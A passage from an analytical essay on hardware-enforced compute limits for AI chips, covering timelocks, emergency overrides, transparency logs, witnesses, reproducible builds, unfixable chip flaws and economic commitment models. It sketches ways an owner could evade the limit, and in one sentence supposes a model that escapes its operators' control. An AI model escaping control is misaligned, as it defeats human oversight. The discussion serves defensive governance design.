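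Nobody spotted the bug during the waiting period before it took effect, and the delay then held up the repair. The same thing could happen on A's chips if nobody with the right skills examined an update while it waited.

Many designers conclude that a system needs a faster route for emergencies, when a quick response can make a large difference. *Legitimate Overrides*, an analysis of how blockchain projects respond to attacks, reports a median containment time of about 30 minutes for small groups of key-holders and about 90 minutes for elected or appointed councils. Votes by token-holders took days.

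An emergency route can cancel the protection a timelock gives. Suppose A's chips impose a six-month delay on updates signed by five of seven signers, but immediately accept an emergency patch signed by six. If A can persuade six signers, B gets no warning. B can count on only as much notice as the shortest delay on any route that could loosen the limit without B's consent. This includes indirect routes, such as an instant update that shortens the timelock to one day.

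Rollups often have this weakness. IPTF, a group that publishes on Ethereum's website, cites a 2025 study that found 86 percent of 129 rollups allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. Even L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, which requires an exit window of at least seven days for most upgrades at its middle level of maturity, exempts upgrades made by a project's security council. It compensates with a rule that blocking withdrawals indefinitely should require compromising at least 75 percent of the council.

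A safer emergency route lets people pause activity without letting them change the rules. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) suggests allowing any single member of a security council to delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, so that the others have time to act. The equivalent for A's chips would be a temporary ban on large training runs, which one signer could impose within minutes. B would lose nothing from a pause, but A might lose a good deal, so the chips would need to limit how long a pause could last and how often each signer could impose one.

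Another approach is to allow a quick change only when the device itself can confirm the emergency. For projects at the highest level of maturity, L2BEAT wants councils to intervene promptly only for serious bugs that the blockchain can verify. Its example is Polygon zkEVM, a rollup that enters an emergency mode if someone submits two valid proofs that contradict each other. A's chips could do something similar if they received two genuine signatures from one device on conflicting statements about the same moment. Many other faults, such as a routine that undercounts operations, would leave no proof that a chip could check.

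## Publishing every update in a public log

A timelock gives B time to respond only if B knows that the wait has begun. A's chips are in A's own data centres, and someone can bring in an update on a disk. If B learns of the update only when the old limit disappears, the six-month delay has not helped B. The usual remedy is a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which every authorized update must appear.

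If A listed its updates on an ordinary website, it could later delete an entry or show B a different list from the one it showed everyone else. Transparency logs use hashes to make both actions detectable.

### How a log proves what it contains

Suppose the log holds eight updates.

1. The operator computes the hash of each update, giving h₁ to h₈.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ give h₃₄, and so on. It pairs the results in the same way to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashes those two into a single root.
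3. It signs a checkpoint, a short statement of the root and the number of entries.

Changing one character of any update would change the root. A chip can confirm that the third update is in the log without seeing the other seven. The operator sends it three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, which together are called an inclusion proof. The chip hashes the update to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₃₄ with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. It then compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries has only about 20 hashes and fits easily on the disk that carries the update.

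A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. If B saved the root when there were only four updates, it has h₁₂₃₄. The operator sends h₅₆₇₈, and B checks that hashing the two together produces the new root. If the operator had later altered the second update, it couldn't find a hash to send that would produce the new root when combined with h₁₂₃₄. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes.

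### Two versions of the same log

These proofs don't stop A from keeping two logs. The ninth update could repair a fan controller in the log A shows B but remove the limit in the log A gives its chips. Each log would pass its own consistency checks, because A never deletes anything from either. B could discover this split view only by comparing the root it received with the one the chips received.

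Independent witnesses make that comparison for everyone. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness countersigns a checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with the checkpoints the witness has already signed. A witness that has signed the version with the fan repair will therefore refuse to sign the other one. Chips and readers ignore any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed.

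Suppose there are ten witnesses and a checkpoint needs signatures from seven of them. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never does that, so A would have to corrupt four. If five signatures were enough, A could show one version to five honest witnesses and the other to the remaining five, without corrupting anyone.

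A could also show B an old but genuine checkpoint from before the ninth update. Witnesses' signatures alone don't prevent this, so B has to ask the witnesses for the latest checkpoint or insist on one with a recent date.

The witnesses need to be independent for the same reasons as the people who sign updates. A Transparency.dev post reports that custodians are running 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small open-source machines built for witnessing. A single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and the post calls for more independent organizations to join. B would want to run a witness for A's log, but if B's signature were compulsory, B could veto any update by refusing to witness it.

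### Refusing what isn't in the log

Some logs only report what has happened. Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of logs, covers the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, and lets anyone look for certificates that an issuer should not have granted. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a second version of the system with a stronger aim, which is that browsers and other clients would eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in a log. Issuers would then have to log every certificate.

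The difference matters to B because A could ignore a mere duty to log its updates and leave out the one it wants to hide. If A's chips require an inclusion proof before they install any update, A has to publish the update before it can use it.

The chips should check proof that the update is in the log. Certificate Transparency has relied on a log's signed promise to add a certificate. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that clients of newer logs check inclusion proofs instead. If A's chips accepted a promise, a log under A's control could sign one and never publish the update.

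In 2024, Apple introduced a system of the stricter kind called Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Each server attests to the hash of its code, and the device looks for a matching release in the log. Users' devices would therefore send nothing to a version that secretly kept their data unless Apple had logged that version first.

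Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on the servers. It has since begun extending the system to Google's data centres, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an additional append-only ledger of the hardware there. Apple alone still approves the software, so it can make any change it likes, but it can't do so secretly as long as the log and the servers' attestations work as designed.

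An iPhone user can protect himself by withholding his data, but B has no data to withhold because A's chips do A's own work. The chips themselves therefore have to reject unlogged updates, even if the government that owns them wants those updates installed. The log is then only as reliable as the tamper protection around the code that checks it.

*CHAINIAC*, a research design for ordinary software updates, puts the check on the device that installs the update. Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *CHAINIAC*, divide the work among several groups:

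1. A minimum number of developers approve and sign a release.
2. Witness servers check it against a published release policy.
3. Some of those witnesses rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the developers' file.
4. If enough witnesses agree, they sign the release collectively and add it to the log.
5. A user's device accepts the release only with those approvals.

The witnesses' signatures also link releases to each other, so a device that has missed years of updates can verify the newest one without downloading the whole history. It can do this offline, starting from a version installed at the outset, which would suit chips with no internet connection. Nikitin and colleagues tested a prototype on packages from Debian, a version of Linux, with more than a hundred verifiers. Each release took a witness about five minutes on average, mostly to rebuild the program.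 That is very little time for a chip whose firmware might change a few times a year, although firmware for AI chips could take longer to rebuild than an average Debian package.

### Finding out what an update does

A log entry may contain only a hash, in which case B can see that A has approved something new but not what it is. The witnesses can't help because, according to Transparency.dev, they don't examine the contents of entries. Auditors who know the particular system are meant to do that.

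B's engineers would first need the firmware file and would much prefer to have the source code, the human-readable version that programmers write. They would also need evidence that A's file was built from that source code, because A could publish harmless source code and sign a file built from something else.

Reproducible builds solve this last problem. Compiling the same source code twice can produce slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file and hash. In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) combined such builds with a log for APT, a widely used Linux package manager. Their system ensures that the source code is available and matches the program users install.

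Apple discloses less. It publishes the finished software for every release but the source code for only some components, under a limited-use licence. Researchers have to study the rest as machine code, which is slow and makes a well-hidden change easier to miss.

A would probably resist publishing its firmware in full, since rivals could copy it or search it for weaknesses. *CHAINIAC* allows a compromise in which only the build verifiers see the source code, under a non-disclosure agreement. B could accept this if its own engineers were among the verifiers. But a successful rebuild shows only that the file matches the source code, so the engineers would still have to read the code to learn whether it enforces the limit.

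They also need time to do so. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the update becomes available before then. If A took 90 days to release its code after logging an update, B would lose half of a six-month timelock before its engineers could begin.

Publishing code may reveal little if few people read it. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (2019), Shaanan Cohney, David Hoffman and colleagues studied the 50 initial coin offerings (sales of digital tokens to investors) that raised the most money in 2017. The companies selling tokens often made promises about how their software would limit what insiders could do. Cohney and his colleagues compared these promises with the code and found that a significant fraction of the issuers had kept central control, which they had not previously disclosed, through code that let them modify the rules.

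Anyone who could read the code could have found those powers, yet the offerings still raised more money than any others that year. This is only a limited warning for B, because many buyers in the 2017 boom hoped to resell their tokens quickly and had little reason to study the rules. A government relying on A's limit for its security would have a strong reason to read every line.

### Signatures that never reach the log

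A log can prove that it contains a particular update, but B may also want proof that A hasn't signed any others. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving someone signed an update is trivial, because the signature is the proof. Proving that someone did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

B doesn't need that proof if all of A's chips require an inclusion proof before installing an update. An update that A has signed but kept secret can't change a chip until A logs it, and then B can see it. An update could remove this requirement, but A would have to log that update too, so B would get at least one warning.

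The logging requirement has to cover extensions of old versions as well as new versions. Otherwise A could still agree to a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for a hidden data centre. If the chips there accepted only logged extensions, A could not keep the arrangement secret.

Aarne and Petrie instead propose constraining the signers, using a signing device that numbers its signatures and does not issue conflicting ones. The device could be a guarantee processor like those on the chips. Suppose version 7 of the firmware expires on 30 June, and the approvers agree that version 8, which has a lower limit, will run from July to September. A's signature alone is enough to extend version 7.

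Once A's processor had signed version 8, it would not sign an extension of version 7 for the same months. If A signed the extension first, the processor would not sign version 8, and A would have to explain the missing signature to the other approvers.

B could also use the numbers to find signatures it hasn't seen. If A has published signatures 41 and 43, B can ask for number 42. Withholding the most recent signature would leave no gap, so the processor would need to attest to the last number it had used. The scheme would fail if A had a copy of the key outside the processor. A therefore could not keep an ordinary backup, and if it lost the processor, it might lose its ability to approve updates.

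### Punishing what nobody can see

Economists have studied why it matters whether outsiders can observe a broken promise. A central bank that fears losing the public's trust may keep inflation low even without a binding rule, but only if people can tell when the bank has broken its word.

Matthew Canzoneri examined this difficulty in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1985). In his model, the central bank sets the money supply using a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold. When inflation turns out high, the public can't tell whether the bank made an honest mistake in its forecast or caused a boom on purpose and blamed the forecast.

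People can still deter the bank from cheating by withdrawing their trust for a while whenever inflation exceeds a certain level, whatever the reason. But forecasts sometimes go wrong, so the public will occasionally punish an honest bank, and the economy will suffer a period of high expected inflation.

Without a log, B is in a similar position. Suppose it watches the electricity use of A's data centres for signs of an oversized training run. It sees a suspicious pattern in 80 percent of years when A has lifted the limit, but also in 10 percent of years when A has not. If A lifts the limit in 5 percent of years, about 70 percent of the suspicious patterns B sees will be false alarms. Even if A never lifts it, B has a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in five years. B will often punish A for keeping its promise if it starts racing after each alarm, but waiting for better evidence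 gives A less to fear from breaking the promise.

A log that A's chips enforce lets B react to the update itself. This also helps A, which can keep its promise without worrying that a busy month in its data centres will set off a race. B would still have to watch for tampering and for chips without the limit, since neither would appear in the log.

### How much a log is worth to B

A log reveals a change but doesn't prevent it. If A's chips had a log and no timelock, B might read about the update only on the day the limit disappeared, and would lose almost as much as if it had never found out.

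In the base case, B loses 4 if an update takes it by surprise and 0.5 if it has a full 12 months to prepare. Suppose the timelock is 12 months long and B notices and understands 90 percent of harmful updates as soon as A logs them, but misses the rest until they take effect. Its expected loss from an update is then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85.

B gains 1 if the limit lasts, so it needs credibility above 0.85/(1 + 0.85), or about 0.46. The threshold would be 0.33 if B noticed every update in time and 0.80 if it noticed none. Over five years, B could accept a yearly chance of amendment of up to 14.4 percent, or 19.7 percent if it noticed every update in time.

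Almost half of the expected loss comes from the one update in ten that B misses. B's engineers may catch nine out of ten harmful changes in tests, but A will have its best programmers disguise the change that removes the limit. If B would catch that change only half the time, its expected loss rises to 2.25 and the credibility it needs rises to 0.69. A 12-month timelock would then be worth no more to B than a six-month timelock on updates it always noticed.

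## The view that a device nobody can update is less credible

A could avoid the problem of signers, delays and logs by building chips that accept no updates. The limit of 10²⁶ operations would be fixed at manufacture, and B would never have to ask who holds the keys. This should appeal to anyone persuaded by the strict view, but the flexHEG designers reject it. If nobody can repair the chip, it may stop enforcing its limit, and the limit itself may become irrelevant if it can't be adjusted. A may also find another way to evade the limit if it becomes too burdensome.

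### Flaws that nobody can repair

Even devices that receive regular updates contain some code that nobody can change. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone starts by running code written into the chip when it was made, which the rest of the system trusts implicitly. That code checks the first signature, so if an attacker could rewrite it, none of the later checks could be trusted.

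In 2019 a flaw in this code became public. According to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, it affected Apple's A5 to A11 chips, and no firmware update could fix it. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published another flaw, in the A12 and A13. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported that the affected devices will stay vulnerable permanently. Together, the two flaws affect nine successive generations of Apple's chips, even though Apple has strong commercial reasons to get this code right.

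An attacker needs physical access to the device to use the newer flaw, as TechRepublic's *New Apple Exploit Exposes Millions of iPhones Worldwide, No Software Fix Available* (2026) notes. This reduces the risk for people who keep their phones with them, but it doesn't help B, because A keeps all its chips in its own buildings and can work on them for years.

Apple can repair everything above that bottom layer. If A's chips accepted no updates, all their enforcement code, including the routines that count operations, merge logs between chips and hold back imported data, would be as permanent as Apple's boot code. There is far more of this code than there is boot code, so there are far more places for a mistake.

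Server processors with confidential computing, the closest thing on the market to the hardware A would need, have had many such mistakes. Intel and AMD addressed more than 80 vulnerabilities in February 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026). One, in Intel's version of confidential computing, could have led to full compromise. Updates fixed many of these problems, sometimes before customers had to act. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw that could undermine the integrity of protected workloads on some recent processors. Google had already applied a fix to its customers' machines when Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed the flaw in April 2026.

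The same record shows that flaws can go unfixed, or be fixed late, even when a vendor can update its devices. In October 2025, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had broken the confidentiality of encrypted data in server memory. AMD planned no fix, because it doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks. It made an exception for a flaw in its security processor, even though exploiting that flaw also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for it dated 2 December 2025. An attack described in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) broke the memory protection of both Intel's and AMD's products. For two other flaws, AMD published fixes in August 2026 but planned to give server makers some of the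 necessary firmware only in November and December.

An update channel therefore doesn't guarantee B a repair, but repair is impossible without one. Suppose A has a 10 percent chance each year of finding a way around the limit on its own chips. If nobody can repair them, the limit's credibility over five years is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, well below the 0.8 that B needs in the base case. Now suppose the chips accept updates, and repairs cut that yearly chance to 2 percent, but there is also a 2 percent chance each year that an update removes the limit. With these two risks each year for five years, credibility is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, so B can hold back.

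This assumes that A installs the repairs. If A has found a flaw that lets it get around its own limit, it will want to keep the flaw. Aarne and Petrie point out that if owners can decline updates, nobody can make them patch flaws in the original firmware. So the chips' firmware would have to expire, as it does in Aarne and Petrie's basic design.

Dalrymple's view of software offers some hope for a chip that needs no repairs. He argues that a project by DARPA, the American military's research agency, showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, by proving mathematically that it behaves as intended. He is less sure that anyone can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. His original plan for flexHEG called for a tamper-proof device with no software bugs, but Petrie and colleagues think key aspects of that plan are probably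 unachievable in the first versions. A proof also covers only the behaviour that the engineers specified. If they forgot that A could export a half-trained model and load it again, A could evade the limit even though the chip worked exactly as specified.

### A limit that loses its meaning

Even if the chip has no flaws and A never trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, B may lose the protection it wanted, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

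At that rate, after five years of progress A could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would have needed about 180 times as many, or 1.8 × 10²⁸, when it announced its limit. It could do this without exceeding the limit. The factor is about 20 if the halving time is 14 months, and about 4,000 if it is five months. The estimate comes from past language models and may not hold for future ones, but even the slowest rate in the range would make the limit very different from the one B agreed to.

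The effect depends on why B wanted the limit. If B wanted to avoid falling behind, it can still get that as long as its own chips have the same limit, because better algorithms help both sides. But if both sides feared that a sufficiently powerful model could cause a catastrophe, better algorithms will bring them closer to building one every year, even if neither breaks a rule. Aarne and Petrie argue that improvements in efficiency also help whoever has the most computing power, so it may be enough to govern the most advanced models as they change. Doing that requires someone to be able to change the limit.

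A limit may also end up counting the wrong thing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that new ways of training and running models could change which measurements matter to regulators, and they favour mechanisms that can adapt. For example, if a model becomes much more capable by using more computation to answer each question, a limit on training will not cover the improvement.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, made flexibility an essential requirement so that decision-makers could change the rules as much as they liked without making new hardware. It also argued that penalties after a violation may be useless if the violation has already caused a catastrophe.

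Dalrymple wants the rules to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments can use the chips to respond to an AI emergency. Suppose a lab discovers that an ordinary-looking kind of training run produces a model that escapes its operators' control. The signers could broadcast a rule against such runs, and chips everywhere would begin to refuse them within minutes. Even a data centre that lets no data out could receive the broadcast through a one-way link. If nobody could update the chips, governments would have to find the data centres and persuade or force their owners to stop.

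A fast update helps B if it tightens A's limit. But if the same process can loosen the limit, B gets ten minutes' warning instead of six months. Dalrymple addresses this by combining fast updates with his restrictions on future rulesets, but early devices probably couldn't enforce those restrictions.

### Promises that became too expensive

Governments have often fixed their exchange rates to convince people that inflation will stay low. In June 1979, Chile set its currency at 39 pesos to the dollar and presented the rate as a strong commitment. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) describes what followed. Inflation stayed above international levels, which made Chilean goods expensive abroad, and by 1981 the country was importing far more than it could pay for. Real interest rates reached 58 percent, mainly because lenders already expected a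 devaluation.

The government kept the peg until June 1982, when it had to devalue anyway. Output fell by 14 percent that year, and the central bank's losses averaged 10 percent of national income from 1982 to 1985. Cukierman and colleagues think an earlier change would have cost much less. Outside shocks caused part of the recession, and inflation stayed moderate afterwards, so the commitment wasn't a complete failure. But its strength led the government to keep it after it had stopped making sense.

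Argentina went further with its convertibility law of March 1991, which fixed the exchange rate at 10,000 australes to the dollar. This became one peso to the dollar when the country changed its currency in 1992. The law required dollar assets to back almost all the money in circulation, and only Congress could approve a devaluation. A year after the law passed, Cukierman and colleagues called it one of the strongest commitments in Latin America, but warned that even strong commitments can fail.

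Argentina's currency peg worked very well for several years. Inflation fell from more than 2,000 percent in 1990 to about 4 percent in 1994. Then Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued in January 1999 while Argentina was in recession. Argentina couldn't devalue in response, and its economy shrank every year from 1999 to 2002.

In June 2001, Argentina's Congress voted to link the peso to a mixture of the dollar and the euro once the two currencies were equal in value. The change was meant to make the system less rigid, but it also reminded people that Congress could amend it. Another law that year declared bank deposits untouchable, yet in December the government limited withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. By the end of that month, the president had resigned and the country had stopped paying much of its debt. Congress ended the one-to-one rate in January 2002. By late June, a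 dollar cost almost four pesos and more than a fifth of the workforce was unemployed.

Lenders had expected trouble. At the end of 2000 they charged Argentina's government about 8 percentage points more than the American government to borrow in dollars, and by the end of 2001 more than 40. Those figures mostly reflect fear of default. The gap between peso and dollar interest rates better reflects fear of devaluation. Schmukler and Servén (2002), in *Pricing Currency Risk under Currency Boards*, found that investors almost always charged extra for the risk of holding pesos, and sometimes a great deal.

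Such a premium gives a rough estimate of credibility. If lenders expect a devaluation to halve the value of their pesos, and think there is a 10 percent chance of one within a year, they need about 5 percentage points of extra interest to break even. B has no such market from which to estimate the yearly chance that A will drop its limit.

Hong Kong's commitment has lasted much longer. Since October 1983, its government has kept the Hong Kong dollar at about 7.8 to the US dollar through a currency board that backs its notes with US dollars. During the Asian financial crisis, overnight interest rates briefly reached 280 percent, and in 1998 the economy shrank by about 6 percent. House prices fell by more than half over the next few years. The government kept the exchange rate, although Schmukler and Servén found that investors had demanded a premium here too for the risk that it would be abandoned.

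Argentina wrote its exchange rate into a statute, whereas Hong Kong's constitution requires full backing for the currency but doesn't name a rate, so the difference can't be that Hong Kong had the stricter law. Hong Kong was better able to keep its promise because it had large reserves and little public debt, and its wages and prices could fall when the exchange rate couldn't. The authorities also changed how the system worked in 1998 and 2005 while keeping the rate close to 7.8.

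These cases suggest that B should ask how much A's limit might hurt A in a bad year, as well as how firmly A has fixed it. But a government can abandon an exchange rate in a day, whereas A would have to replace its chips, which could take years. The greater danger is that a damaging limit gives A a reason to attack its own chips. If A is desperate for a larger run, it will spend more looking for a flaw, which will raise the 10 percent chance in the earlier example.

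### Waiting to commit

A may never install a permanent limit. Haubrich and Ritter (1992), in *Commitment as Irreversible Investment*, compare making a binding promise to building a factory, which a company can delay but can't reverse. Waiting has some value because it lets A commit later or not at all.

They illustrate this with a regulator who can promise never to rescue failing banks. There are two periods, and the second is equally likely to bring good times or a financial panic. Being lenient is worth 4.2 in either case, while being tough is worth 6.2 in good times and 0 in a panic. If times are good now, the choices are as follows.

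| Regulator's choice | Value now | Expected value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to be tough forever | 6.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| Be lenient forever | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Be lenient now and decide again later | 4.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 |

The promise is better than permanent leniency, but waiting is slightly better than both. Making toughness more rewarding in future good times wouldn't change the choice, because a regulator who waits can still be tough then. The decision depends on how much the regulator would regret the promise in a panic. If leniency in a future panic were worth 3.8, waiting would be worth 9.2 in total, so the regulator should make the promise now.

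*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) applies the idea to a central bank that sees each year's economic shock and then decides whether to bind itself permanently to zero inflation. In the paper's main example, a permanent rule is better than permanent discretion whatever the shock. But the bank can also commit next year, so it prefers to wait in 30.1 percent of cases, when the shock is large. If the shocks become 10 percent more variable, that share rises to about 35 percent. The uncertainty about AI is much greater, and a surprise may take years to work through, so A could have reason to wait much longer.

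Still, their argument justifies delay better than it justifies never committing. The bank in the example has only a 0.25 percent chance of going five years without adopting the rule, and waiting does it relatively little harm, because the result is a period of higher inflation. In the race between A and B, however, B won't wait while A decides. A's payoff was about 0.36 if B didn't trust the limit and 1 if B did. If a permanent limit that turned out to be a terrible mistake would be worth nothing to A, A should still accept one unless the chance of such a mistake exceeds 64 percent.

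Cukierman and colleagues ask how strong a commitment a government should make when it may have to break its word. In their model, the temptation to devalue, x, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a. Only a dependable government incurs a penalty, b, for breaking its strongest promise. The public believes the government is dependable with probability α.

A surprise devaluation is worth x²/(2h) to the government, where h measures its dislike of inflation. A dependable government therefore breaks its promise when x exceeds √(2hb). Working through their equations gives a simple condition. If some temptations are large enough to make it break the promise, it should commit only if

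a < ⅔(1 + α)√(2hb).

If α is 0.8, the largest possible temptation can be at most 1.2 times the level at which the government gives in, so the chance of a broken promise is at most one in six. If the government expects to break its word more often than that, it is better off promising nothing.

In this model, governments make strong promises only when they will probably keep them, and Cukierman and colleagues observe that the promise may not be necessary by then. Similarly, A might install a permanent limit only after it had lost interest in larger runs, when B had little to fear anyway.

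### The strict view's reply

A defender of the strict view can accept nearly all of this and still object that, while it may be foolish for A to bind itself permanently, that doesn't give B any reason to trust a limit A can change.

The reply succeeds against the argument from outdated limits. If A's chips still stop at 10²⁶ operations after five years, A has kept its promise, even if the promise is now worth less to B. B was wrong to want a limit on computing when it needed a limit on what models can do. A lower initial limit would have left some room for progress, though nobody would have known how much.

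The option-value argument doesn't make an amendable limit credible either. It explains why A would prefer to keep its options open, which B already suspected. Haubrich and Ritter argue, like Lohmann, that a rule can still be a commitment if its maker would lose something by breaking it, but the strict view is about a rule that A can amend without losing anything.

Argentina may even help the strict view, since Congress could repeal the convertibility law and eventually did. But the law had held through seven years of stability and more than three of recession. If a rule becomes ruinous, its owner will look for any way out, and forbidding amendments removes only one. The reply is therefore partly right about rigid rules. They can last a long time, but B shouldn't treat a limit as permanent just because A has no legal or technical procedure for changing it.

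Security flaws are much harder to dismiss on the strict view. An unwise promise still binds A, but if A can get around the limit on a chip nobody can repair, A isn't bound at all. B therefore has to lower its estimate of the commitment's credibility, in the sense that matters on the strict view. Refusing all updates protects B from a signed update that removes the limit, but it also means nobody can fix a flaw that lets A bypass it.

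In the earlier example, repairs cut the yearly chance of a successful attack from 10 percent to 2. The updatable chip is then more credible as long as the yearly chance of a harmful update is below about 8.2 percent. If A alone holds the key and loses nothing by signing a harmful update, that chance could easily be over 50 percent, and B should prefer the chip nobody can repair. Independent signers, or a way to limit updates to repairs, might bring the chance below 8.2 percent. But B can safely hold back for five years only if the chance is below about 2.4 percent. Between those two thresholds, B should still race, even though the updatable chip is more credible than the one nobody can repair.

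## Separating repairs from changes of rule

If A's chips accepted repairs but rejected any update that loosened the limit, the strict view would give little reason to object, because A could no longer amend its promise. The flexHEG designers would lose the power to raise an outdated limit, but they could still fix flaws, and the need to fix flaws is their best argument against a chip nobody can update.

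A repair replaces code, and whoever can replace the code that enforces the limit can remove the limit without changing the figure of 10²⁶. The security firm zkSecurity describes the same weakness in rollups. Some of these networks accept transactions only if a program called a verifier confirms a mathematical proof that they are valid. But in most rollups, an attacker who gained control of the upgrade keys could take all the users' funds, for example by installing a verifier that accepts any proof.

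The chips therefore need a way to test what an update does, without relying on the signers' description of it.

### Different signatures for different updates

The simplest test is whether an update changes a number or the code. Petrie and Aarne, for example, suggest that changing a parameter could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. A's chips could keep the limit in a parameter file. When a new file has three of seven signatures, the existing firmware reads the number and accepts it only if it lies between, say, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. This check is easy to program correctly, and mislabeling the update can't affect the result.

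Three signers then can't raise the limit above 10²⁶. But a fix to the counting routine is new code, so it might need six signatures, and the same six signers could also approve a counter that always reads zero. Tiers make small adjustments easy, but they don't separate repairs from changes of rule.

Blockchain projects have the same problem. Base, a rollup developed by the exchange Coinbase, gave a security council a role in approving upgrades in April 2025. The approving group must have at least eight members, a 75 percent quorum, and enough members from outside Base to block a decision. These requirements determine who approves an upgrade, and they are the same whether it makes a repair or changes a rule. After L2BEAT revised its framework in mid-2025, Bankless reported that only eight of 136 projects had reached even this level of maturity, the middle one in the framework.

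L2BEAT's rule for the highest level comes closer to separating repairs from other changes, because it allows instant upgrades only for bugs that the blockchain can verify. However, detecting a bug doesn't ensure that the upgrade will only fix it, so signers could add another change to an urgent repair.

### How much freedom to allow within a range

If signers can move A's limit within a range, someone has to decide how wide the range should be. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) proves that, under certain conditions, the ideal rule for a central bank with private forecasts is just a cap on inflation, with complete freedom beneath it. Canzoneri, who studied such banks, had expected the ideal rule to be complicated.

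In their main example, the bank privately observes θ, the inflation rate that would best suit current conditions. This rate averages zero and varies independently from one period to the next. People have already set wages in the expectation of inflation x, and the bank chooses actual inflation, μ, to minimize

½(U + x − μ)² + ½(μ − θ)².

The expression in the first bracket is unemployment. Its natural rate is U, and it falls when inflation is higher than people expected. The second term is the loss from missing θ. The bank's best choice is (U + x + θ)/2. People anticipate this and expect inflation to average U, so the bank chooses U + θ/2. If it could commit in advance, it would choose θ/2. The temptation to surprise people therefore adds U to inflation in every period, whatever θ is.

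A rule requiring the bank to choose θ/2 wouldn't work, because nobody else can see θ and the bank would exaggerate it. The bank only wants to exaggerate upward, so the rule needs a cap but no floor. The cap limits how much the bank can gain by exaggerating, and still lets it choose low inflation when θ is low. Athey and colleagues also considered rules that punish high inflation with worse outcomes later, and found that the best rule never does this.

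The table gives the best cap, calculated from their equations, when θ is equally likely to take any value from −4 to 4 percent.

| Temptation, U | Average inflation without a cap | Best cap | Share of periods in which the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.27% | 37% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.76% | 62% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.35% | 82% |
| 4 | 4% | 0% | 100% |

As the temptation grows, the best cap falls and the bank reaches it more often. When the temptation is 4 or higher, the best rule leaves the bank no freedom.

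The proof that a cap is best depends on two conditions. A higher θ must always make the bank want more inflation, which economists call single crossing. The distribution of θ must also be regular, which in this example means that (1 − P)/p falls and P/p rises as θ rises, where p is the density at θ and P is the probability of a lower value. An even spread or a bell curve meets this second condition. A distribution with many small values and a separate cluster of very large ones can fail it, and another rule might then be better. This could matter for AI if most years are uneventful and a few bring enormous breakthroughs.

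For A, θ would be its scientists' private judgement of how large a training run is worthwhile and safe. A will be tempted to exaggerate that figure, and B can't check it. The result suggests fixing a maximum of 10²⁶ and letting A set any lower limit it likes. If an experiment alarmed its scientists, A could cut the limit to 10²⁵ the same day, then restore it to 10²⁶ once they understood what had happened. Neither change would need B's consent.

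We can't take the right level for the cap from this model, because in it the bank and the public share goals, while A and B are rivals. A's temptation may also be so large that it would stay at the top of the range nearly all the time. Athey and colleagues also assume that society can legislate the cap, so they show what kind of cap to choose but don't give B a reason to believe that A can't lift it.

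They add that the cap should respond to conditions that everyone can observe. The top of A's range could follow a published schedule, for example halving every eight months to offset the estimated progress in algorithms. After five years, the top would be about 5.5 × 10²³. The chips could apply the schedule using their own clocks, without anyone signing an update. But if progress were slower than estimated, the schedule would restrict A more than either side intended.

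### A permanent core

Designers could put the code that enforces the top of the range in a permanent core, beneath layers that signers can replace. The core should be small, because nobody can correct a mistake in it.

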